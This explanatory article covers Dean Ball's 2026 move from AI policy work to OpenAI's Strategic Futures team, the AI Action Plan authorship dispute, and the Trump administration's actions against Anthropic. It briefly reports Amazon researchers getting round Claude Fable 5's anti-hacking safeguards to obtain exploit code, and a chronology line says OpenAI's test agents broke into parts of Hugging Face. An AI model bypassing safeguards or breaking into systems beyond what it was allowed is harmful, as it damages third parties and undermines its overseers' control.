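# OpenAI's hiring of Dean Ball, former White House AI adviser

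## What did OpenAI and Dean Ball announce in June 2026?

On 18 June 2026 Dean Ball, a writer on artificial intelligence policy and a former White House adviser, announced that he would join OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He started on 6 July as Head of Strategic Futures, leading a new team of the same name. From April to August 2025 Ball had worked in the Trump administration on the AI Action Plan, its statement of federal AI policy, though White House officials have since disputed how much of the plan is his. Between the two jobs he worked at a think tank and wrote a newsletter criticising both the AI companies and the government.

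### The announcement

Ball gave the news to Axios, which published it as an exclusive titled *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. The same day, he explained the move at greater length in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

Ball wrote that he had founded the newsletter on two ideas. The first was that frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) are a new kind of institution and will need new arrangements with the rest of society. The second was that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on roughly the scale of the Industrial Revolution, will make new ways of governing possible and will itself need some regulation. He later added a third idea, which explains his move to OpenAI. He argued that some of the most important decisions about governing frontier AI will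 take shape inside the labs, and that the labs may make some of them outright. He thought all of this would stay "hopelessly abstract" while he looked at it from outside, so he had to "go inside". He said this applied only to his own career, and that other people can do good AI policy work without joining a lab.

Ball says he had been thinking along these lines for a few months when OpenAI asked whether he was interested in the role.

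When Axios asked Ball why he chose OpenAI over another lab, he cited the talent and energy of its staff and its research record, saying that many of the key breakthroughs of the last few years came from there. He gave a reason more closely related to policy in his post, where he wrote that he had talked with OpenAI's leaders over several years and believed he shared many of their objectives and values.

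Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer and now Ball's manager, told Axios that Ball had thought seriously about the questions frontier labs need to get right, including risk and governance. "We won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing," Kwon said, adding that he wanted Ball to "pressure-test" the company's thinking. Ball expected no stark disagreements, but he said that nobody at OpenAI would approve his writing in advance and that he would have turned the job down without that freedom.

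The team is small and reports to Kwon. It covers catastrophic risk, the use of AI to improve AI, the effect of AI on jobs, and relations between the labs, governments and society. Ball wrote that the team would work on public policy, such as proposals for legislation, and on internal governance, meaning the rules, bodies and people that determine how a lab trains, tests, uses and releases its models.

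Ball kept his ties to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the think tank where he had been working. In *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, FAI's two senior executives, Graves and Bodach (2026), said that he would stay on as a non-resident senior fellow and described the change as closer to an expansion of the relationship than an exit. They also welcomed the appointment as good for American leadership in AI.

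### Ball's career before OpenAI

Ball came to AI late and rose quickly. He graduated from Hamilton College with a history degree in 2014, after student internships at the US Senate and the Department of Commerce, and for most of the next ten years his work had little to do with technology. Ball writes on the *Biography* page of his website that he worked at the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, from 2014 to 2020. He spent the first four years on state and local policy and the last two running its Adam Smith Society. He then became executive director of the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation, which awards a full scholarship to undergraduates and runs a debating programme for schools.

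He next worked at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, as senior program manager of the State and Local Governance Initiative. The initiative gave state and local governments research on economic development, workforce training and tax policy. Ball therefore knew state government before he knew AI policy, which is relevant because much of the later argument about AI law in the United States concerns the division of power between Washington and the states.

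Ball turned to AI in about 2024, when he joined the Mercatus Center at George Mason University as a research fellow in its Artificial Intelligence and Progress Project. He dates his writing career from that post. He also started Hyperdimensional, which he introduced as an experiment and a passion project about emerging technology, public policy and the future of governance, with AI as the main technological focus. Towards the end of this period he was briefly a non-resident fellow at FAI, his first role there.

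Ball had been at Mercatus for about a year when the White House hired him in April 2025, Nihill reported in *OSTP taps policy scholar Dean Ball as AI, emerging tech advisor*. He became senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. Before joining the administration, he had publicly raised concerns about it. Nihill cited a post in which Ball warned that the government's dismissal of recently hired staff would have been "an existential threat" to the AI Safety Institute, then the federal body for testing AI models, because nearly everyone there was a recent hire. In another post, Ball observed that Trump and the Republican Party were trying to expand the president's personal control of the government while companies were building advanced AI, which might make such control more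 achievable than anyone had imagined.

Ball stayed at OSTP for a little under four months, during which he also advised the National Science Foundation on AI and co-chaired several federal AI committees. The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. On 11 August, Ball announced that he was leaving, as Dille reported that day in MeriTalk, a government-technology outlet. He was returning to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), now as a senior fellow, to work on AI policy and new models for governing emerging technologies, according to FAI's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025).

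Ball explained his departure from government by writing, "Ultimately, I believe my skills are better suited to public writing and scholarship," in a statement that ExecutiveGov's *Dean Ball Appointed Senior Fellow at Foundation for American Innovation* quotes. That reason fits a little oddly with the management job he accepted at OpenAI ten months later. The two are not strictly at odds, since he kept his newsletter and forthcoming book, but by June 2026 he had evidently decided that scholarship from outside was no longer enough.

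During those ten months Ball also taught a course on frontier AI governance at Yale Law School and held a visiting fellowship at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He was a policy fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that wants private bodies to take on part of the work of governing AI, and he advised METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The fullest public list of these roles is in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that opposes him. Its account of his posts mostly matches his own.

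### How a frontier lab works, and who deals with it in Washington

Ball's case for joining a lab depends on how labs use models before releasing them. After a lab finishes a model, usually only its own staff can use it for a time, sometimes for months. Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model for its own work, often before the public can use it or knows that it exists. Staff might have the model write software, look for security flaws, or design and run experiments. Laws and tests that apply only when a company releases a product would miss all of this, so the lab's internal governance matters most during that period.

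One kind of internal use gets particular attention. A lab can use a model to help develop the next one, which, being better at research, can do more of the work on the model after that. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. People use the term both for engineers who get more done by directing AI tools and for a process that runs with hardly any human involvement, and the two have very different implications for policy. Ball wrote two posts on the subject in *Hyperdimensional* in February 2026, four months before the OpenAI announcement. He subtitled the first "Thoughts on the automation of AI research", and in the second he discussed what policymakers should do about it.

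OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls that company through its power to appoint the board of directors. Ball answers to Kwon, and the company's executives answer to the board. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares on the stock market when Ball agreed to join. A listing would add public investors to the people the board has to satisfy.

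OSTP, Ball's former employer, drafts policy and coordinates it across federal agencies, but it does not test AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the government's civilian body for testing them. It assesses the national security risks of new models and is the government's main point of contact with the AI industry. Ball defended its staff in early 2025, when it was called the AI Safety Institute.

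In spring 2026, the government hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday in April and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were uneasy about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months. So by the time Ball's move became public, the White House could already refuse to work with someone because of their past employer in the AI industry.

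### Ball's position at the end of 2026

Ball appears to still be in the job, though Paul Roetzer, who runs the AI education firm SmarterX, doubted in August 2026 that the arrangement would last. White House officials had complained about Ball to the press, and Roetzer guessed that OpenAI was already under a lot of pressure to end the arrangement.

In September Ball was giving interviews under his OpenAI title. He told Berruezo (2026), in *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, that his team's job is to imagine a wide range of possible futures and suggest what people can do now to steer towards the better ones. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”*, covered a lecture he gave at Harvard on 22 October. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on its website on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which lists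 him as Head of Strategic Futures. No departure had been reported by early December, five months after he started.

### Chronology, April 2025 to December 2026

- Mid-April 2025: Ball joins OSTP as senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- 11 August 2025: Ball announces that he has left OSTP and is rejoining FAI.
- February 2026: Ball attacks the Pentagon's move to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier is too risky for defence contracts.
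- April 2026: The White House removes CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days.
- June 2026: The administration forces Anthropic to withdraw its newest models over export rules, about a week before Ball's announcement.
- 18 June 2026: Ball announces that he will join OpenAI.
- 26 June 2026: Ball publishes an essay with 35 recommendations on AI policy.
- 6 July 2026: Ball's start date at OpenAI.
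- July 2026: OpenAI's test agents break into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- 19 July 2026: Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael insults Ball on X, as Axios reports in *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026); White House adviser David Sacks has also criticised him.
- August 2026: Unnamed White House officials criticise Ball in Business Insider and the New York Post, as Gazetteer SF notes.
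- 20 August 2026: Strategic Futures launches its blog with a post by Ball (2026), *Introducing Intelligence Age*.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases its GPT-6 Astra model.
- September 2026: OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national safety rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.
- 22 October 2026: Ball lectures at Harvard.
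- 18 November 2026: OpenAI publishes the lecture as an essay.
- Early December 2026: No outlet has reported that Ball has left OpenAI.

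## How much of the AI Action Plan is Ball's work?

Ball was very probably the main drafter of the AI Action Plan, though he acknowledged in 2025 that he did not decide its contents alone. The evidence for his authorship comes from his own interviews, public thanks from his boss and press reports from the time. Three White House officials anonymously disputed it a year later, after he had fallen out with the administration.

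### What the plan contains

President Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025 to replace President Biden's executive order on AI. The White House published it six months later as a report to federal agencies. Ford listed its three pillars in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The pillars contain about 30 objectives, each with a short explanation and a list of actions for particular agencies. Hujber, writing for the innovation nonprofit SSTI, put the number of actions at over 90.

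Much of the plan is about building and selling AI faster. The full text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of a public database of AI policy documents. The White House proposed speeding up environmental permits for data centres, letting them use federal land and expanding the electricity grid. It also wanted American companies to sell allies complete packages of chips, models and applications, and the government to enforce its export controls on advanced chips more strictly.

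In the plan, the White House told agencies that hand out AI-related money to consider a state's AI rules first, and to limit funding where those rules might make the funding less effective. This is milder than a ban on state AI laws, and the White House added that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" ones. Full preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, would have required an act of Congress, and Ball has said the plan was meant to cover only what the executive branch could do by itself.

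The plan also says a fair amount about safety, mostly framed as national security. The White House wanted CAISI, the government's civilian testing body, to evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The plan also proposed new guidelines and test facilities for evaluating AI systems more generally. On biosecurity, it recommended requiring any institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers.

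Another objective was research into interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead a programme with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described this work, together with research on control and robustness, as central to the plan. That seems to overstate its importance, since it is one objective among 30. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought all three of the plan's interpretability recommendations looked useful for the security of frontier AI.

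Critics gave more weight to other parts of the plan. The Revolving Door Project stressed its deregulation, its pressure on states and its instruction to remove references to climate change and diversity from federal guidance on AI risk.

### How Ball says he drafted it

Ball gave his fullest account of the drafting in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview recorded a few weeks after he left government. The White House had given OSTP the lead within days of the inauguration, and he joined in mid-April. "For the vast majority of that process, I personally held the pen," he said.

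Holding the pen means keeping the master text and deciding which comments go into it. This gives a drafter some real power because agencies often ask for conflicting changes and, in Ball's description, the drafter settles the conflict. OSTP has little other power, since it controls no other agency's budget and cannot give agencies orders.

Ball says that by late April, when he had been in the job for two or three weeks, the draft was already about 75% similar to the published version. He explained that he had done most of the research before he joined, and that the plan ended up close to notes he had made in February for the public consultation. He also had more than 10,000 public comments to draw on, and found some of them very useful on subjects he knew less well, such as power for data centres. He has not said how much text his colleagues had written before he arrived, so his account leaves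 some doubt about who did the earliest work.

Clearance, the process of getting agencies to approve a text, took the next two and a half months. Normally the White House invites every agency with a stake in a policy to discuss it and comment on drafts. Ball thought this would lead to leaks and unhelpful comments, and that some of the better ideas would be dropped, so he sent each agency only the objectives that concerned it. An agency named in any proposed action saw all the actions under the same objective. The Commerce Department was named so often that it saw nearly the whole plan.

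Ball likened the plan's review to 20 to 40 small clearance processes running at once. Offices inside the White House received the full draft about a month before publication. The agencies received it at the very end, and Ball asked them to approve only their own parts.

He had this freedom because the plan is not legally binding. It is a set of recommendations, and Trump did not sign it. In an August 2025 podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, Ball said he had largely designed and run the process but had checked it with people above him. He also described using AI to simulate objections agency lawyers might raise. He did not give it the draft, because White House rules forbid putting such documents into a language model, and he said no AI wrote or edited any of the plan.

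In the same interview he said he was "not the single author", many people had contributed a lot, and a very small number drove the text. He claimed "a lot of creative direction" for himself. He was less careful with Statecraft, saying "I wrote the plan" at one point.

### The dispute over authorship

For about a year, nobody seems to have publicly challenged Ball's credit for the plan. MeriTalk reported in August 2025 that Ball had played "a large role" in developing it. It also quoted a post by Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, thanking Ball for his "tremendous work on the AI Action Plan".

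Descriptions of his role varied more after that. When he announced his move to OpenAI in June 2026, Axios wrote that he had helped shape the administration's early AI policies. Graves and Bodach, of his own think tank, credited him with "co-authorship" of the plan. A month later, Axios called him a former White House "architect" of the plan. The Revolving Door Project named him the plan's primary author.

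In August 2026, the New York Post published an exclusive headlined "OpenAI risks White House relationship with hiring of 'nuisance' AI policy executive" (listed in Ground News' roundup *OpenAI Strategist Dean Ball Argues Frontier AI Labs Must Counterbalance State Power*). According to SmarterX, three White House officials told the Post that Ball had exaggerated his role. They described him as a junior-to-mid-level analyst whose ideas his colleagues regularly ignored, and one called him "at best a nuisance, and at worst irrelevant".

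The Post did not name the officials. In *Do you know Ball?*, a column for Gazetteer SF, Hayes suspected that one was Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had insulted Ball in July, because Michael appeared to have reposted the article. This is weak evidence, since people often share articles they had no part in. The Post also attributed the remarks to White House officials, and Michael works at the Pentagon.

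Kratsios's post is the best single piece of evidence. He ran the office that produced the plan, and he posted under his own name less than three weeks after the plan was published, when he had no obvious reason to help Ball win an argument about authorship. But people often praise a departing colleague, and Kratsios did not specify what Ball had written.

The officials had a motive to play down Ball's role. By August 2026 he had called the Pentagon's action against Anthropic "a psychotic power grab" and had written that nobody he knew in the administration had any frontier AI experience. The officials were also warning OpenAI about having hired him. But Ball has a motive to play up his role, since the plan was better received than he had expected and having written it helps his reputation. Later press descriptions add little evidence, because most could have come from Ball or from one another.

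The officials may be right about Ball's rank, but that doesn't settle how much of the plan he wrote. The White House has three grades of assistant to the president, and Ball told Statecraft that he had expected to need a promotion to the lowest of them before he could get anything done, but found that people cared much more about who knew the subject. OSTP had perhaps 25 or 30 staff when he left, so a mid-level adviser who knew AI well could easily have ended up drafting its most important document.

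The officials' claim that colleagues regularly ignored Ball's ideas is harder to accept, at least for the plan. Shortly after the 2024 election, Ball published proposals for the incoming administration, including ways for it to take AI safety seriously, and Kratsios recruited him in the following months. If Ball wrote the late April draft and three quarters of it survived, the administration accepted much of what he wrote. But the three-quarters figure is his own, and the officials may have meant other work.

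Still, Ball did not have the final say over the plan. He said that Trump's objective for it was American dominance in AI, and that a White House staffer's job is to carry out the president's aims. In the copy posted by Ernest Chiang, the introduction carries the names of Kratsios, the White House AI adviser David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was then acting as national security adviser, but not Ball's. These officials could have removed anything they disliked. Ball shaped the wording, chose many of the proposals and settled some disagreements between agencies. That is a lot of influence for someone four months in government, but calling him the architect of Trump's AI policy greatly overstates it.

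### The two executive orders

Trump signed executive orders on AI the day the plan came out, and the Revolving Door Project calls Ball the "primary architect" of two of them. In Executive Order 14318, Trump told agencies to speed up environmental permits for data centres. In Executive Order 14320, he set out to promote exports of American AI, from chips to applications.

Ball's own claims about the orders are vaguer. In the Statecraft interview he said "we" when discussing them, and remarked that they were short because "they were written by a writer", without naming the writer. He did explain the thinking behind the data centre order. Biden's order had concentrated on federal land, but Ball didn't think land was holding up construction. He also disliked the politics of that approach, because people might feel that the public was making a sacrifice for distant billionaires.

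Ball's responsibilities make a large role plausible. After Rubio reorganised the National Security Council in late May 2025, Ball says, its work on anything related to AI passed to him by default. But the orders are commands from the president to federal agencies, so they went through the traditional clearance process that he had avoided for the plan. That gave more people a chance to change them. The watchdog also calls him "primary architect" in a profile meant to show how closely he is tied to Trump, so the group has a reason to make his role sound large. I would treat him as an important contributor to both orders and leave "primary architect" as the watchdog's opinion.

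### Ball's view of the plan a year later

Ball discussed the plan again in June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The notes published with the interview call him the plan's "primary staff drafter", which is probably the most accurate short description of his role.

Ball thought the plan read like three dozen separate objectives, without a strategy that tied them together. He said it should have been more explicit that the government needed to prepare for AI agents able to do many kinds of work. He had also wanted detailed proposals for particular sectors, such as hospital record-keeping and the veterans' health system, but ran out of time.

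The largest gap Ball identified in the plan was AI governance, which he had worked on before entering government and returned to afterwards. He said the mood inside the administration had made it difficult to raise, and much of it was also a matter for legislation. In hindsight, he would have included more on what officials should do when AI became frightening and how they could avoid panicking. This slightly supports the anonymous officials, since the main drafter evidently could not include everything he cared about.

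Ball estimated that the administration had completed 30% to 40% of the plan in its first 11 months, which he considered pretty good. This is a rough guess by someone assessing his own work from outside government. He said some of the progress, especially on military uses, was classified, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

Two of his examples are easier to check, and neither is clearly a finished item from the plan. He praised the administration's work on nuclear power but admitted that it was not directly in the plan. Trump had signed four executive orders on nuclear energy in May 2025, two months before the plan appeared. The second example, which the plan had called for, was work on the process for connecting very large electricity users, such as data centres, to the grid. Energy Secretary Chris Wright formally directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to take this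 up in October 2025 and asked for final action by 30 April 2026. In June, after that date had passed, Ball was still expecting an announcement within days.

Ball was also impressed by the military's adoption of AI and its support for start-ups building autonomous machines. He thought career civil servants and more junior political staff were carrying out the plan well, but complained that their superiors were reacting to events without thinking about what was in the plan.

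His main example was the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models that month. Ball said the administration had imposed them on "all non-US persons" with 90 minutes' notice. A central aim of the plan was to persuade other countries to rely on American AI, and he had spent part of the previous year assuring foreign officials that the US government would not suddenly turn the models off.

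## Why did OpenAI want a new policy team in mid-2026?

OpenAI said little in June about why it wanted Strategic Futures. It already had a lobbying staff and had just published a detailed plan for regulating frontier AI. In the four months before Ball's appointment, however, the Trump administration had blacklisted one frontier lab, set up a scheme for testing new models and forced two models off the market. The most plausible reason is that OpenAI wanted people whose main job was to think ahead about changes like these, although Kwon did not mention the administration's actions in his statement.

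### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they later disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In early March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stopped the military from using Claude and defence contractors from using it on Pentagon work. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government had never before applied that label to a US business.

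The Pentagon made two designations under separate statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief to the appeals court in Washington that it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March.

The courts have reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

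In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and Axios expected the government to appeal its loss in California.

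The designation had much less effect outside the Pentagon. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution in June that other agencies were still using Anthropic's models. He said the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency within the Pentagon, had also kept its contract. By then the White House had a strong reason to want access to Anthropic's newest work.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the executive order

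In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks without human help. The company judged it too dangerous for general release. It gave the model first to 12 American technology and financial firms and then to about 40 more, so they could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws. Anthropic consulted US security agencies about this decision, but no official had ordered it.

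Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials who had spent a year removing rules on AI. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the White House began drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the supply chain designation and use Anthropic's new models. It also briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for vetting models. The Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI had a direct stake because Axios judged that its GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos. People at the leading labs said the labs were cooperating, and Axios reported that the labs saw this as a way to avoid harsher measures.

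In late May, the White House seemed ready to sign an order on testing and had invited AI executives, but it abruptly postponed the event, Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump signed a very similar text on 2 June. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said an earlier version had given the government 90 days to review a model. He called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because labs could take part without delaying their releases, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) from NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site.

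In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised a compulsory licence or approval before release.

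The labs could formally ignore the scheme, but testimony to a House committee in July made that look unwise. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, called the order the current framework. He said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow it, S&P Global (2026) reported. They knew this because the bureau had used one of those tools ten days after Trump signed the order.

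### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but has much stronger safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round some of the safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this during a call with White House officials about something else. Herrera and Nolan found that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so that day.

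On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

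The two sides give different accounts of the warning. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had not heard beforehand that the government was treating Fable as a national security threat. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to the controls only as a last resort. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reproduced the official's remark. Both accounts could be true if all the pleading took place that Friday.

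The government probably overreacted to the flaw itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's own tests, all eight other models it tried could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Kessler said that the government makes independent assessments and had acted on its evaluation of the risks, but he confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision.

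The order's likely legal basis was a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials had often used this power for chips going to China, but never to cut off all foreigners from a product already on sale. They did not publish the order or explain why they had singled out Anthropic.

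Some observers saw the order as more punishment for Anthropic after its fight with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection and said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

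In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." The request suggests that officials were not only interested in punishing Anthropic, although they gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline rather than a request.

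### OpenAI's policy paper

On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI had set out the process it wanted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It asked Congress to base a national law on the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had developed, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Companies would have to assess their models for severe risks, publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and pay for an independent audit every year. In return, Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. States could still regulate other matters, such as child protection and the environmental effects of data centres.

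The company also wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it more money and staff. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response. These terms are fairly favorable to labs, since the developer makes the final decision.

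SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) understates the gap between the two approaches by describing them as slightly different. OpenAI wanted a civilian body in charge of testing, but Trump gave the central role to the NSA. OpenAI's tests would be compulsory, with published results, while the government's scheme was voluntary and its measurements classified. Trump's order was also concerned mainly with hacking, while OpenAI wanted to cover biological and nuclear threats, loss of human control over AI and recursive self-improvement as well.

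OpenAI avoided a public quarrel over this. Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right" and visited the White House on 3 June. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy and lobbying department, Global Affairs, told Politico that the company was pleased with the order but would press Trump to move testing to CAISI. He also worried that nobody had defined how capable a model had to be before the NSA got involved.

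Ball's team would take on two subjects where OpenAI's paper had left some of the hardest work undone. The first was recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI called potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade, while admitting that policymakers had no reliable way to measure progress towards it. The second was the assessment of powerful internal deployments, which OpenAI wanted outsiders to carry out using standards that CAISI had not yet written. OpenAI published the paper a month before Ball started, so it had already chosen its main positions when he joined.

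### Explanations for the hire

Ball mostly explained why he said yes. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had been too busy with his book and other work to act on the idea of joining a lab until OpenAI approached him "a little while ago". He thought the foundations of AI policy might be laid in the next 18 to 24 months. He repeated that the subject was too abstract from outside a lab, and said the White House had not seemed an especially good place to think about it either.

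Ball was already interested in recursive self-improvement and had published two posts on it in February. Only he and OpenAI know who approached whom, but Ball said he had worked with OpenAI's senior leaders on designing the team. If so, the export controls almost certainly did not prompt the hire, because Lutnick sent his letter only six days before the announcement. His account also suggests that OpenAI shaped the team partly around him rather than simply filling a vacancy.

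Ball also described a practical need. Lehane's department has to respond to proposals from Congress, 50 states and foreign governments, while the new team would look six to 12 months ahead and work closely with technical staff. This is the best available account of what OpenAI lacked, though Ball had not yet started work there when he gave it.

Kwon's explanation was that Ball would test the company's thinking. Employers often say this about new executives, so his statement alone is weak evidence. OpenAI did accept Ball's condition that nobody would approve his writing in advance, which would be an odd concession if it only wanted a spokesman. It also knew he could be blunt, since he had publicly called the export controls "simply cartoonish" days before the announcement. Outsiders could confirm Kwon's account if OpenAI changed a decision after Ball objected, but they would probably learn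 of it only from someone at the company.

Some journalists looked for a commercial motive. The Next Web linked the hire to OpenAI's planned stock market listing and discussed it alongside the recruitment of Noam Shazeer, a leading AI researcher, from Google. It reported that OpenAI had filed for the listing and had spent $34 billion the previous year, and that 42 state attorneys general had opened an investigation into the company within days of the filing. The link between the listing and Ball's hiring is an inference from timing.

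The inference is reasonable. Anthropic had also filed for a listing that month, and Kahn thought the export controls could deter its investors. OpenAI's investors would also worry about sudden government action. Still, long-range policy research seems a slow way to reassure them.

Access to Washington is a weak explanation for the hire, although The Next Web also called Ball an insider whom OpenAI was securing just as a competitor came under pressure. OpenAI already had better access than Ball could offer. On 17 June, the day before the announcement, Altman sat beside Trump at a G7 meeting in France. Ball had been out of government for ten months and was publicly attacking its treatment of Anthropic. Axios wrote, more carefully, that OpenAI had gained "someone who knows government". Ball knew how officials draft a policy and get agencies to accept it, which was useful to OpenAI even if the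 White House disliked him.

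## How does Ball think frontier AI should be governed?

Ball wants the law to make frontier labs publish their safety plans, and he wants government-licensed private auditors to check that the labs follow them. He opposes a central regulator that would approve each model before release. In 2025 he proposed shielding certified labs from many lawsuits. He developed most of these views between late 2024 and June 2026, before he started at OpenAI, and some of them changed during that time.

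Ball came to AI governance as a self-described sceptic of regulation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a podcast, he admitted that technological revolutions can go badly for people, citing the move from hunting and gathering to farming. But he worried that regulating AI too early might lock society into a bad arrangement and create the world people wanted to avoid. This helps explain why he prefers several competing bodies to one agency.

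### Labs as a new kind of institution

In his June 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ball described the frontier lab as a new centre of political and economic power. His favourite comparison is with the birth of modern finance in the Dutch Republic and Britain, where governments came to rely on private lenders to pay for wars, and the lenders relied on governments for law and protection. Ball thinks labs and the state already depend on each other in a similar way. He also wrote, when he announced his move to OpenAI, that the labs may make some governing decisions themselves.

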